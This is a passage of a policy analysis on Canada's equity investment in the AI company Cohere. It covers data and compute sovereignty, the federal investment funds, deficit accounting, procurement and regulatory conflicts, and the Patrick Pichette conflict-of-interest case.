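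Fortune (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build sovereign AI, and these efforts favour local companies. Cohere may also face this difficulty in Europe. Stan (2026) notes in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* that Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a definition that nobody has tested. An office in Berlin would not by itself make Cohere European-owned. Firmer Canadian control may make it harder for Cohere to count as sovereign in Europe, the market it is buying Aleph Alpha to enter.

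### How sovereign Cohere is

Cohere gives Canadian customers more protection for their data than for other parts of the system. A ministry that installs North on its own machines in Ottawa controls its records, but it loses some of that control if it runs the software in an American company's cloud. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, even if they store it in Canada. The sovereignty of a ministry's data therefore depends more on where the ministry installs the software than on whether it buys from Cohere.

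Cohere also develops its own models, and one already installed on a customer's machines will keep working even if Cohere loses access to foreign suppliers. But losing that access could make it harder for Cohere to train new models, which takes far more computing power than most customers have. In early 2025 Cohere wasn't training its language models in Canada, since it couldn't get enough computing power there, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*. It had used American infrastructure from companies such as Google.

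Ottawa's $240 million contribution was supposed to change that. It helps Cohere buy computing power at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, where Cohere is the anchor tenant, the large first customer that makes a project viable. CoreWeave, a cloud company from New Jersey, builds and operates the facility. The Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* says the project will reduce reliance on foreign infrastructure. That is true of the building's location, which puts it under the authority of Canadian courts, but Cohere still depends on an American company to keep the machines running, and Washington can give that company orders.

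Some Canadian data centre operators objected to public money helping an American competitor. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst replied that the company had chosen CoreWeave through a competitive process. A senior federal official told Hemmadi that Cohere had made the choice, and that no other Canadian AI firm was big enough on its own to justify such a facility. The official added that later awards would probably favour Canadian suppliers. Building with CoreWeave may well have been the quickest way to get the capacity. But it meant the government was paying for computing power located in Canada, a more modest goal than computing power under Canadian control.

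Foreign AI companies can put their machines in Canada too. In October 2026 The Logic named Anthropic as the client for a $10 billion data centre in Nova Scotia. If a customer requires only that the machines be in Canada, Cohere's largest competitors may soon be able to meet that requirement.

Dependence is greatest in chips. Gomez said the Canadian facility would use Nvidia's latest processors, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures federal backing to build multibillion-dollar Canadian AI data centre*. In September 2026 he said that Cohere, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would stay out of chipmaking (Nichols, 2026, *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*). That is surely the right decision for a company of Cohere's size, since designing a chip could consume much of the new money.

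Nvidia also owns shares in Cohere. When Nvidia invests in an AI company, some of the money can return to it as chip sales, either directly or through a cloud operator such as CoreWeave. Canada doesn't share this reason to invest, and Nvidia's participation is weaker evidence that the price was right than a purely financial investor's would be. Having Nvidia as a shareholder probably helps Cohere, because Nvidia gains if Cohere succeeds and might give it better access to scarce chips. But Nvidia cannot protect Cohere from the American government, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries and could in principle restrict exports to Canada too.

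A federal stake should affect control of Cohere most directly, but Canada's small holding would not by itself let it stop other investors from selling. Cohere has more than 60 investors, Trinh reports, citing the data firm CB Insights. Ottawa can already review foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act, and block them on national security grounds, without owning shares.

The stake does reduce Cohere's need for foreign money. Without $1.6 billion from Ottawa, Cohere would have had to raise less or find another investor, who might have demanded a move to California or an early sale. The federal money also gives Canada some say over jobs and headquarters while Ottawa still has instalments to pay. These benefits concern where Cohere is based and who finances it, but the stake does not protect the company from an American restriction on chips, a dispute with CoreWeave or a demand from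 Berlin under its special rights.

Canadian ministries' best protection against a US supply cutoff would be to have Cohere's models already installed on their own machines, a contractual right to keep using the models, and enough spare hardware for several years. Ottawa could buy all of that without becoming a shareholder.

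## The public funds that could make further investments

Months before Champagne spoke, Ottawa had decided to buy stakes in other AI companies too. By December 2026, two public bodies could already do so, and the government had promised two more. Champagne is the minister responsible for the two that could make the largest investments, so his remark carries more weight than ordinary praise.

### The policy before the remark

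Until recently the federal government rarely bought shares in technology companies itself. It mostly gave them grants and loans, or put money into private venture capital funds whose managers chose the companies, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* (2026). In 2025 Joly promised something more direct when she said "We will build Cohere", but she had no dedicated fund for it.

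On 27 April 2026 Carney announced the Canada Strong Fund, the country's first national sovereign wealth fund, with $25 billion of federal money. The launch announcement listed energy, critical minerals, agriculture and infrastructure as sectors, but not AI (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the federal government released in June, called on Canada to "take equity stakes in its best technology companies", as France, Japan and more recently the United States have done. The stakes were meant to keep those companies growing in Canada, secure the supply chain for AI, and let Canadians share the dividends. The strategy created a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund to make these investments and added that the Canada Strong Fund could support "emerging national champions" where appropriate. When Solomon said after the Cohere deal that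 it would not be a one-off, he was restating this policy, which was then almost five months old.

The strategy's figures show how unusual Cohere is. Investors put $3.1 billion of venture capital into Canadian AI companies in 2025, and Ottawa could invest up to just over half that amount in Cohere alone. The more than 3,500 Canadian firms that develop AI have raised about $37 billion to date, an average of less than $11 million each. Ministers say these firms face a scale-up capital gap, a shortage of domestic money for companies that have outgrown start-up funding. Closing that gap would mostly take investments far smaller than the one in Cohere.

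Four public bodies could make further investments. In the table, CDEV is the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which negotiated the Cohere purchase, and BDC is the state-owned development bank.

| Body | Money | Who chooses the investments | Return it seeks | Open in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Not announced | Not announced | No |
| Canada Strong Fund | $25 billion over three years | Its chief executive and board | Market rate | No |
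| CDEV | No fixed amount | Its board, with ministers approving new activities | No set figure | Yes |
| BDC | Tens of billions, mostly loans | Its own staff and board | Enough to support itself | Yes |

### The Canadian Tech Growth Fund

This fund is the only one of the four meant specifically for AI companies. It will offer "flexible growth capital" and, "at times", let the government take equity stakes in the most promising firms. The fund could therefore also make loans, including some that later convert into shares, so it may end up buying much less than $500 million of equity.

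Ben Bergen, who heads the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association, told BetaKit in June that the government wanted the fund to invest on market terms and hold minority positions. The aim is to use public money to draw private investors into deals (crowding in) rather than replace investment they would have made anyway (crowding out). Bergen's members would lose business if the fund crowded them out, so his approval is some evidence that the early plans were reasonable, though he said everything depended on execution.

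Six months later Ottawa still had not announced the fund's legal form, eligibility rules or reporting duties, or who would run it. Who runs it matters most. If BDC managed the money, professional investors would choose the companies, and a minister could truthfully say that the choice was not his. If Solomon's department managed it, officials who answer to him would choose. Several Canadian technology executives have objected to the government picking winners, and their objection would be stronger if the department ran the fund.

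### The Canada Strong Fund

Budget 2026, which Champagne presented on 5 November, settled much of this fund's design. According to Daily Hive's *Federal budget outlines how Canadians could profit from new national sovereign fund* (2026), it will begin as a wholly owned subsidiary of CDEV and become a separate Crown corporation once Parliament passes the necessary law, which the government plans to introduce in the coming months. Its seven directors will be the chief executive, the deputy minister of finance (the department's top civil servant) and five independent members with business or investment experience. It will publish quarterly and annual reports and compare its performance with that of private investments.

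Four days after the budget, Carney named Karen Karniol-Tambour, co-chief investment officer of the American hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, to run the Canada Strong Fund (EconoTimes, *Canada Names Bridgewater Co-Chief to Lead Its C$25 Billion Sovereign Fund*, 2026). The fund is expected to launch in early 2027 (Mann, *Canada Strong Fund Explained for US Investors*, 2026).

The fund has to earn market-rate returns, mainly by buying shares. In April, the Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026) limited it to minority positions alongside private capital, on the same terms as other investors. Under the November version, the fund will still usually invest with private partners, but it may sometimes invest alone if it expects a sufficient return and sees a strong case for wider economic benefits. That exception weakens a useful safeguard, because taxpayers have some evidence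 that a price is fair when a private investor pays it with its own money, and otherwise have to trust the fund's staff.

Companies that already receive federal help, such as grants or loans, will normally offer the fund a chance to invest, which it can decline. The fund can also find companies itself. Cohere already has a federal contribution, so it seems to qualify for the first route if it raises more money after 2027.

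An AI company that has never received federal help would need the second route, and its chances are harder to judge. Vass Bednar, managing director of the Canadian Shield Institute, a policy group, was pleased that the budget's description of what the fund will buy includes "high-growth Canadian companies". But Bednar (2026), in *Canada Strong Notes*, points out that the government has no clear definition of a Canadian company. Lawyers could argue about whether a firm with founders in Toronto, investors in California and a second headquarters in Berlin should count.

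Other signs suggest that AI will come second to construction and mining. In Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), the section "Giving Canadians a stake in what we build" directly follows one on speeding up major projects, while "Helping Canadian innovators scale at home" is in a different chapter. The placement of these sections is weak evidence, but the way the fund plans to raise money from the public is a stronger reason to expect this.

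The government wants to start selling Canadians savings products called Canada Strong Notes in early 2027. Buyers will get their original money back at maturity, regular interest, and an extra return if the fund does well. The notes were still only a plan on 2 December, when Chouiekh (2026), in *Canada Strong Notes will put economic nationalism to the test*, noted that their financial merits remained in question. A power line or a port suits a fund that owes regular interest because it produces cash every year. A young AI company usually spends everything it earns, and its shareholders may wait a decade for a sale. As the fund sells more notes, its managers will have more reason to prefer assets like power lines to AI companies.

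If the fund is really independent, Solomon cannot direct it towards AI either. The strategy raises the possibility of using it for national champions, but the fund's board is supposed to decide based on returns.

### Canada Development Investment Corporation

CDEV has operated since 1982 but had no law of its own until Parliament of Canada's *Canada Development Investment Corporation Act* (2026) received royal assent on 26 March. The Act gives it the task of assisting "the creation and development of businesses, resources, property and industries of Canada". CDEV may buy shares in any entity whose business relates to Canada's economic interests, a test almost any Canadian AI company would pass. The Act requires CDEV to work in Canada's best interests and "in a commercial manner", but it sets no rate of return.

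Ministers have more control here than they are likely to have over the Canada Strong Fund. The finance minister appoints most of the directors with cabinet's approval, and cabinet appoints the chair and chief executive and can remove any director. New kinds of business need approval from the finance minister and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending, according to CDEV's *Latest news and announcements* (2026). Champagne holds the finance minister's role under the Act unless cabinet gives it to another minister.

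CDEV says it is responsible for more than $75 billion in assets, but these include large holdings it manages for the government, and it would have to sell them to raise cash for start-ups. Its access to new money matters more. If the board recommends it, the finance minister can buy new shares in CDEV with money from the Consolidated Revenue Fund, the government's main account. He can also lend it money from the same account. The Act authorises these payments, so Parliament does not have to vote on each one. Ottawa can therefore use CDEV for another purchase the size of the Cohere one much sooner than it could set up a new programme.

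Like other Crown corporations, CDEV produces annual reports for Parliament, but these may contain little about individual companies. Section 21 of the Act bars CDEV's directors, staff and advisers from disclosing information it obtains about companies in which it holds investments. This may partly explain why CDEV declined to release the Cohere terms, but it does not fully justify the secrecy, because the same section allows disclosure with the company's written consent, which Cohere could give. The prohibition also does not mention ministers.

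The same rule covers CDEV's subsidiaries, which will include the Canada Strong Fund until it becomes a separate corporation. The fund's quarterly reports could list its holdings and the performance of the whole portfolio but leave out most of its information about any one company. Parliament could write a more open rule into the fund's own law.

### Business Development Bank of Canada

BDC is the most experienced technology investor of the four. It is a Crown corporation with its own Act and lends mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. A separate arm buys shares in technology companies and invests in private venture capital funds. The law requires BDC to complement what commercial lenders and investors offer, so in principle it should lend and invest where private money is scarce. It supports itself from its earnings and has paid dividends to the government. Like CDEV, it reports to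 Parliament every year.

BDC's staff choose its investments under a government-appointed board. Its 2025 purchase of Cohere shares differed from the October deal in that BDC invested far less, paid the same price as other investors in the round, and did so without a prime minister announcing it. For most Canadian AI companies, this is a more realistic model than the $1.6 billion commitment, and it predates the AI strategy.

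With the two new funds, Ottawa will have at least four public bodies that could buy shares in the same AI company. In April the government promised to review the mandates of all its financing bodies to avoid such duplication, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Strong Fund*. Until it finishes that review, a company that BDC turns down could try the others in turn. That would help a company that BDC had misjudged, but the public would also buy shares in some that BDC had rejected for sound reasons.

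### How shares and grants affect the deficit

Governments like equity partly because of how it appears in their accounts. A deficit is the amount by which a year's expenses exceed its revenue. If Ottawa borrows $100 million and gives it to a company as a grant, it gets no asset in return, so the deficit grows by the full amount. If it instead uses the money to buy shares at a fair price, it has exchanged cash for something of equal value, and the deficit does not change that day. Either way, the government owes its lenders another $100 million.

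The interest costs are also the same, at $3.5 million a year if the rate is 3.5%. If the shares later lose $60 million of their value permanently, the government has to record a loss, which increases the deficit. If the government sells the shares for $150 million, the $50 million gain reduces the deficit. If the company fails, the shares will have cost as much as the grant, but the loss will appear years later, perhaps under a different finance minister.

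This treatment assumes that the price is fair. If a government knowingly pays more than shares are worth, or accepts terms that no private investor would, accountants can treat the difference as a grant and expense it immediately. Whether Canada is investing in Cohere on a commercial basis, as Carney claims, therefore affects the deficit as well as taxpayers' chances of a profit.

Budget 2026 shows why a finance minister might find shares attractive. It projects a deficit of $62.3 billion for 2026–27 and more than $50 billion in each of the following four years, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils Budget 2026 to kickstart "investment supercycle"* (2026). The government has promised to balance its day-to-day spending with its revenue by 2027–28. A $1.6 billion grant to Cohere, paid in one year, would raise that year's deficit by about 2.6%. Buying $1.6 billion of shares would at first add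 only the interest on the borrowed money, about $56 million a year.

The Canada Strong Fund works the same way on a larger scale. Ministers describe its $25 billion as "on a cash basis", which refers to the money that leaves the government's account, not the effect on the deficit. Borrowing the full sum at 3.5% would cost $875 million a year, and the fund would have to earn more than that for the public to make a profit.

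Under normal accounting principles, each instalment to Cohere becomes an asset when Ottawa pays it, and until then the promise is neither an asset nor an expense. If CDEV is the legal owner, the finance minister puts money into CDEV, which then buys the Cohere shares. The government's main accounts might then show only a larger investment in CDEV, and readers would have to check CDEV's reports to see how the Cohere stake was doing. Ottawa could also transfer the shares to the Canada Strong Fund, because the April plan allows the government to add other assets to the fund.

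### Encouraging private investors instead

The AI strategy also gave the finance department until Budget 2026 to explore ways of encouraging people who make money from successful technology companies to invest it in Canadian AI start-ups. Solomon told BetaKit that one model under study was an American tax exemption for qualified small business stock. The exemption lets founders, employees and investors avoid federal tax on some or all of their gain if they hold shares in a qualifying company for long enough.

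That exemption does not require anyone to reinvest. A measure closer to the strategy's wording would postpone the tax for people who do. Suppose an early employee makes a gain of $1 million when her company is sold. If she owes a quarter of it in tax, she has $750,000 left to invest. If she could postpone the tax by buying shares in another start-up, she could invest the full $1 million, a third more, and she would choose the start-up rather than an official.

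The mega-deduction, the main tax measure in Budget 2026, rewards companies that buy equipment but does not directly help people who buy shares. Xinhua reports that the budget's tax changes will cut the effective tax rate on new business investment from 13% to 6.4%. A profitable manufacturer buying AI servers would benefit at once, but a start-up with no profits has no tax bill to reduce, so the deduction would not help it through its expensive first years.

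### Two companies looking for money

In December 2026, a hypothetical Canadian AI company that makes software for hospitals wants $100 million to expand abroad. A second hypothetical company, which trains large models, wants $1 billion, mostly for computing power.

The hospital company would probably start with private investors and then ask BDC to join them. BDC is open, already does deals of this kind, and would not need to supply the whole amount. If the company could wait, the Tech Growth Fund might also take part. A $25 million investment would use 5% of the fund's budget. It would also buy 5% of the company if the company were worth $500 million after the round. The company's size is an advantage because no cabinet member would need to get involved.

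The Tech Growth Fund is too small for the company that wants $1 billion, since its entire budget would cover only half the round. BDC could contribute, but probably not much. The Canada Strong Fund could supply $250 million, or 1% of its initial money, without taking an unreasonable risk, but it has not opened. Its managers would also want private investors to supply most of the other $750 million, and a convincing case that the shares would earn a market return.

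If the company needed an answer that month, it would have to persuade ministers to act through CDEV, as they did for Cohere. The Act contains no application procedure and no criteria for choosing between companies. A chief executive with the right contacts in Ottawa would have an advantage over one without them, even if the second ran a better company. Companies that need larger sums depend more on politicians, at least until the Canada Strong Fund is running.

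### How often Ottawa could repeat the Cohere investment

The $1.6 billion Cohere commitment is more than three times the size of the whole Tech Growth Fund. It equals 6.4% of the Canada Strong Fund's initial money. That fund could make 15 such investments and have $1 billion left, but it will also buy stakes in mines, ports and power projects. If it put a tenth of its initial money into AI, it would have $2.5 billion, enough to repeat the Cohere investment once and spend $900 million on smaller companies.

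It is also uncertain how quickly the fund will invest. If it invested its $25 billion as the money arrived, it would spend about $8.3 billion a year. The Canada Infrastructure Bank, the Canada Growth Fund and the government's Indigenous loan guarantee body together provided $7.9 billion of project financing in 2025, according to the finance department's count in the Government of Canada update. A new organisation with a new chief executive would have to invest more in a year than these three bodies did combined, and it would be wiser to start slowly.

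CDEV has no fixed budget, so how often it can repeat the deal depends on how much Champagne is willing to borrow and how many suitable companies there are. Cohere is the only Canadian company of its kind and size, and it may need more money itself. To keep a 4.5% stake through a later $10 billion round, Ottawa would have to put in $450 million, nearly as much as it has promised the Tech Growth Fund for all of Canada's other AI companies.

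These funds would also have done little to prevent the sale of Taalas, the chip start-up that accepted AMD's offer of about $4.1 billion. The Canada Strong Fund could afford that price, but it buys minority stakes and AMD wanted the whole company. A minority investor can help founders who want to stay independent, but it can do little if they and the other shareholders would rather sell.

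## The government as owner, customer and regulator

Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, an advocacy group started by technology entrepreneurs, objects that the federal government is becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same firms. In Cohere's case, Ottawa has promised to buy shares, pays for part of the company's computing, uses its software and writes the rules for AI. Doing one of these jobs well may make another harder, for example when an official drops a Cohere product that doesn't work.

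Soltys put the objection to Solomon in a November interview, which BetaKit released as a podcast, and asked how much Canadians could expect to know about the government's growing technology portfolio. In the accompanying article, Solomon defends the policy by saying Canada won't wait for others, "maybe people we don't know or don't trust", to build AI. That is a reason to want a Canadian supplier, but it doesn't explain how a government can buy fairly from a company it partly owns.

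### Buying from a company the state partly owns

A government that owns shares in its supplier gains when the supplier charges more and keeps its customers, which conflicts with its interest as a customer in low prices and the freedom to switch. The known federal contracts with Cohere are still too small for this conflict to matter much. In the first to become public, Shared Services Canada, the government's IT department, bought a one-year licence for Cohere's Command A model, starting in November 2025, for $339,000, or about 0.06% of Cohere's estimated current revenue.

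Shared Services put Cohere's model into CANChat, an in-house assistant that had about 11,500 federal users when *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) was published. Those users could also choose models from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which is a useful protection because public servants who find Cohere's model worse can stop using it. The licence was due to expire in November 2026, a few weeks after Carney announced the stake, so whether to renew it would be one of Ottawa's first purchasing decisions as a prospective shareholder.

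A larger contract followed in April 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) agreed to give up to 1,400 of its roughly 5,900 employees access to North, Cohere's main product. Neither side disclosed the price, according to *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department* (Hemmadi, 2026). Sohail Manoussi, Cohere's head of Canadian public sector business, who has an obvious interest in wider federal adoption, called the project "a technical blueprint for how the rest of the federal government will modernize".

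The sale took about a year. The Logic found from internal documents that ISED hosted a full-day workshop in May 2025 where Cohere demonstrated North, and that the department then tested North while also trying a competing platform of its own. The Logic reported in *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* that the August 2025 memorandum between Cohere and the government included no financial commitment. But by December Solomon was saying that such memoranda "are leading toward contracts".

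Testing a product before buying it is good practice, especially against an in-house rival, but Ottawa would have a stronger answer to Hargreaves if it published the results. Outsiders also can't calculate the government's total spending on Cohere, because the price of North is secret and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, won't describe its contract with the company.

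The government intends to buy much more. In its June AI strategy, it promised to be a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, it will do so under the Buy Canadian Policy, which favours domestic suppliers in federal purchasing.

There is a good case for this policy even if the government owns no shares. Sam Ramadori, who advised Solomon on the strategy, struggled to sell to Canadian customers when he ran BrainBox AI, a Montréal start-up later bought by the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies. A federal contract might have helped such a company more than a grant, and the government would have received something for its money.

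Owning shares in one Canadian company gives the government a reason to prefer it to others, a problem that a general preference for Canadian suppliers does not create. Coveo, a Montréal firm whose technology helps chatbots give better answers, has signed a memorandum with Ottawa much like Cohere's. If both firms bid for the same work, Coveo will be competing against a company that the government partly owns. Even if officials judge the bids fairly, Coveo may doubt it and decide that preparing a bid isn't worth the expense.

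### What a large contract would do to the shares

Suppose Ottawa signed a contract with Cohere worth $100 million a year. In October investors valued the company at roughly 50 times its revenue. If they valued the new revenue at the same multiple, Cohere's valuation would rise by $5 billion and Canada's estimated 4.5% stake by $225 million, a paper gain equal to more than two years of spending on the contract.

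Investors would probably pay less for this revenue than for sales to an unconnected company, since a customer that is also a shareholder may be buying for political reasons. Taxpayers wouldn't receive any cash from the gain until Canada sold its shares.

Overpaying Cohere would also be a bad deal for Canada. If the government paid $10 million a year more than the software was worth, Cohere's annual pre-tax profit would rise by $10 million. Canada's share of that would be $450,000, and the other $9.55 million would belong to Nvidia, Schwarz and the other owners. On these figures, a finance ministry would have no reason to pay Cohere more than it would pay any other supplier.

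The temptation to overpay Cohere is more political than financial. A minister can announce a rising valuation as a single large figure, while the cost of an overpriced contract is spread over several departments' budgets. A contract could also help Cohere raise its next round at a higher price, which would make the October investment look wise.

### One department with several roles

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada bought Cohere's North a year after agreeing to give the company up to $240 million for computing, according to the department's register. If North disappointed its users and the department cancelled the contract, MPs would ask why it had given Cohere so much money. Officials could avoid that question by renewing the contract.

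The department may also have to decide how much of the $240 million Cohere must repay, since part of the money is repayable under certain conditions. Insisting on repayment would do Canada little harm as a shareholder, because for every $100 Cohere repaid, the government would receive $100 and its stake would lose about $4.50 in value. Any pressure to be lenient would come from the government's other aims, since Cohere could otherwise spend the money on the jobs and computing capacity it promised in October.

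### Regulating a company the state partly owns

Canada had no general AI law when the strategy came out in June 2026. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) had lapsed in January 2025. The strategy promises consumer privacy legislation, online safety laws and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products. It also promises more transparency, including watermarks on AI-generated content, but gives few details of how any of this will work.

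For now, companies such as Cohere must follow a federal privacy law from 2000. The Privacy Commissioner, who enforces it, reports to Parliament rather than to a minister, so a government stake should have little effect on how the commissioner handles a complaint about Cohere. The conflict is more serious for future rules, because ministers will draft them while also being responsible for the investment.

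Solomon's advisers disagree about how strict those rules should be. In his *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Taylor Owen, who studies media and democracy, calls for amended privacy and online harms laws to cover AI. His proposals include mandatory human review of important automated decisions, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. Daniel Debow, who chairs Build Canada, wants "clear and lightweight" rules and no revival of AIDA. Build Canada, which is also Hargreaves's organisation, is therefore unlikely to worry mainly that ownership will make regulation too lax.

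The state's interest as a shareholder could affect its rules, such as those on human review. If a bank used North to sort loan applications and a new law required an employee to check every rejection, North would save the bank less money, and the bank might buy fewer licences. An official who knew this might argue for a weaker rule without mentioning Cohere.

But stricter rules could also help Cohere. A law that made it harder to send personal records abroad would increase demand for software that customers can run on their own machines, which is what Cohere sells. As a shareholder, the government gains from whichever rules suit Cohere, including some that Cohere's competitors would find hard to meet. Smaller Canadian firms that build their products on American models could lose business under such rules.

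The government also makes rules for its own use of AI. A Treasury Board directive requires departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. But the board also oversees spending and would like automation to save money, so it would have to weigh those savings against the rights of people whose benefit claims a system wrongly rejected.

Solomon appointed 28 people to the task force in September 2025. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, among the advisers on safe AI and public trust. She is well qualified, and her recommendations included support for open-source technology and better ways of sharing sensitive data. The group also included academics with no evident stake in the company, such as Owen. Governments normally consult companies about rules, but they need to take more care when they are about to become shareholders in one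 of those companies.

### What Cohere's safety promise requires

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says its goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks of advanced systems. That makes it a research body, with no stated power to inspect a company or delay a product. The June strategy gave it another $50 million.

Cohere was already working with the institute before the investment. In June 2025 the company said the two would collaborate on AI research, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The October commitment, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, adds only that the purpose is "to champion the safe development and use of advanced AI". Cohere could meet this commitment by continuing a joint research project and speaking at a conference.

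A commitment that protected the public would give the institute access to each new model a set number of weeks before release. It would also let the institute publish its findings and require Cohere to respond to serious problems before selling the model. The government could still obtain this without a law, by making such tests a condition of its contracts. As a large customer, it would have considerable bargaining power, and its departments need to know about the same faults that worry a regulator.

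The right to publish matters most, because the institute is part of ISED. If its researchers discovered that North could leak confidential files, the fault would be in software their own department uses, made by a company it has funded. The news could reduce the value of the federal shares. The researchers might well publish the finding anyway, but they would be safer from pressure if the contract already said they could.

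### The Patrick Pichette case

Besides the conflicts between the government's roles, Patrick Pichette's appointment raised the question of whether an official could benefit personally. Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, was a partner at Inovia Capital, the Montréal investment firm that backs Cohere. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*, Pichette led Inovia's investment in Cohere, and he joined the company's board in 2025.

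That autumn he also sat on Solomon's task force, which listed him under his Inovia title. In his submission, he said Ottawa should declare Cohere Canada's "national LLM champion, and fuel it with large-revenue contracts". He proposed deals worth more than $1 billion each in the public service and defence (Hemmadi, *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*, 2026). Sacra put Cohere's annual recurring revenue at about $210 million at the time, so one such deal would have equalled nearly five years of sales.

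Pichette pointed out that American investors use their connections in Washington and big business to win contracts for companies they own, and argued that Canada should do the same. He also wanted the government to make the country's eight largest pension funds invest in a new venture capital fund. Solomon had asked for advice on scaling up champions, so it is not surprising that a venture capitalist recommended one of his own investments, but readers of the submission needed to know that his firm would profit if Ottawa agreed.

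Less than a year after urging the government to give Cohere huge contracts, Pichette became chief executive of Digital Transformation Canada, which the government launched on 3 September 2026. The agency is taking over buying and running the federal government's technology, and part of its task is to use Ottawa's purchasing power to support Canadian technology companies. It is the agency best placed to award the contracts he had called for.

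MPs on the House of Commons government operations committee questioned him on 19 November. He told them he had taken the job for $1 a year and would give a government stipend to charity, according to CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). He had left Cohere's board in September and "cut all ties" with the company. He had also resigned from Inovia, though he remained a "passive shareholder".

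Pichette acknowledged knowing over the summer, before he took the job, that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment (McIntyre, 2026, *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*). He said he had no part in Inovia's decision to invest again in October. As a director, he could hardly have avoided knowing about such important talks. The timing of the government's first approach to him about the job matters more, because he had a duty to act in Cohere's interests until September.

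The low salary shows that he didn't take the job for the pay, but it doesn't affect what his investments might gain. Inovia co-led Cohere's previous round, and investors' valuation of the existing business has almost tripled since then. Pichette told the committee he had no idea whether Inovia still held Cohere shares. Three weeks earlier, Cohere had publicly named the firm as an investor in its new round.

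### How well his safeguards would work

As his main safeguards, Pichette said he would put his Inovia investments into a blind trust "in the coming weeks" and leave decisions involving Cohere to the agency's new chief operating officer. He also said he was working closely with the federal ethics commissioner.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling the owner about any trades. This works well for publicly traded shares, because the trustee can replace them within days, and the owner then no longer knows which companies he has a stake in. An interest in a venture capital fund is much harder to sell. Pichette knows what Inovia owned when he left, and if the trustee can't sell his interest, that knowledge could stay accurate for years.

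Preventing conflicts of interest therefore depends mostly on the second safeguard. For Carney's own investments, the commissioner combined a blind trust with a conflict of interest screen, under which other officials keep the prime minister away from decisions that could affect companies he had held. Pichette's arrangement is similar, but the chief operating officer, who is presumably his subordinate, would decide whether to buy from Cohere while knowing that Pichette had called it a national champion. It would be safer to send those decisions to someone outside the agency.

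Even a strict screen would miss some of the most important choices. If Pichette decided that every department should use AI on government-owned machines, or that suppliers must develop their models in Canada, he would greatly improve Cohere's chances without making a decision about the company, though both policies might be sensible. The Conflict of Interest Act offers little protection here because it doesn't treat an interest in a decision of general application as a private interest.

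None of this means Pichette acted improperly, and a rule that excluded everyone with technology investments would leave the government with few experienced candidates. Ottawa could have avoided most of the difficulty by making his appointment conditional on the blind trust and the screen. Instead, he was still setting up the trust 11 weeks after he started, and the government had announced the Cohere investment in the meantime.

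### Which safeguards apply to Cohere

Governments that own companies and also do business with them usually rely on the same few protections. In December 2026, most of the protections that applied to Cohere were incomplete.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Position for Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length ownership | Keeps the people who manage the shares apart from those who buy or regulate | Partial: CDEV negotiated the deal, but under ministers' oversight |
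| Open tendering | Lets rivals compete on published criteria | Unclear for the main contract |
| Recusal | Keeps officials out of decisions that could enrich them | Promised by Pichette |
| Published holdings | Lets the public see what the state owns and on what terms | No: Ottawa has not disclosed its percentage or rights |
| Audit | Checks whether officials followed the rules | Available, but only after the event |

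Separating ownership from purchasing would achieve little if the same ministers directed both. Solomon signed the 2025 memorandum with Cohere, publicly defends the investment and leads the government's AI policy. Giving another minister responsibility for AI legislation would reduce the conflict more than moving the shares to another federal body.

Shared Services has already run a competition that could serve as a model for tendering. In January 2025 it invited suppliers to offer AI productivity tools to federal departments, and it approved a short list that included IBM, Microsoft and the Ottawa start-up Copoly.ai, but not Cohere. According to an internal memo that Hemmadi obtained, the department planned to reopen the list in spring 2026 for "other vendors, including Cohere". Reopening the list is fair to any company that missed the first round, but naming Cohere in advance gives the others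 reason to wonder whether officials have already decided.

A recusal is also hard to check without a public record. The ethics commissioner's office posts a public notice when it recommends a screen, but not when an official sets one up voluntarily, CJME reported. Champagne had set up a voluntary screen to step back from some decisions about Alto, the state-owned company planning a high-speed railway, because he had close ties to one of its employees. The commissioner thought his involvement too remote to create a conflict. If Pichette's screen is also voluntary, the public may have to rely on his own description of it.

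Federal funding of companies has raised concerns about conflicts of interest before. At a parliamentary hearing, Bloc Québécois MP Nathalie Sinclair-Desgagné questioned Navdeep Bains, a former industry minister, about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal fund that financed clean technology. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she said the fund's minutes showed that many board members had declared conflicts over pandemic relief payments but had not recused themselves. She said Bains's department had the minutes, and he replied that he had received no such information.

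The Auditor General can examine federal contracts and contributions, including those with Cohere, but usually does so years after the money is paid. Auditors will then need a record of which products the department tested, who compared them and who recused themselves. ISED could start by keeping and publishing that record for North.

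## How the United States government takes stakes in technology companies

When Canada published its AI strategy in June 2026, BetaKit noted that the United States had also begun taking stakes in domestic technology firms, including chipmakers and quantum computing companies. The largest American stake is in Intel, and the government obtained it by adding a condition to grants it had already awarded.

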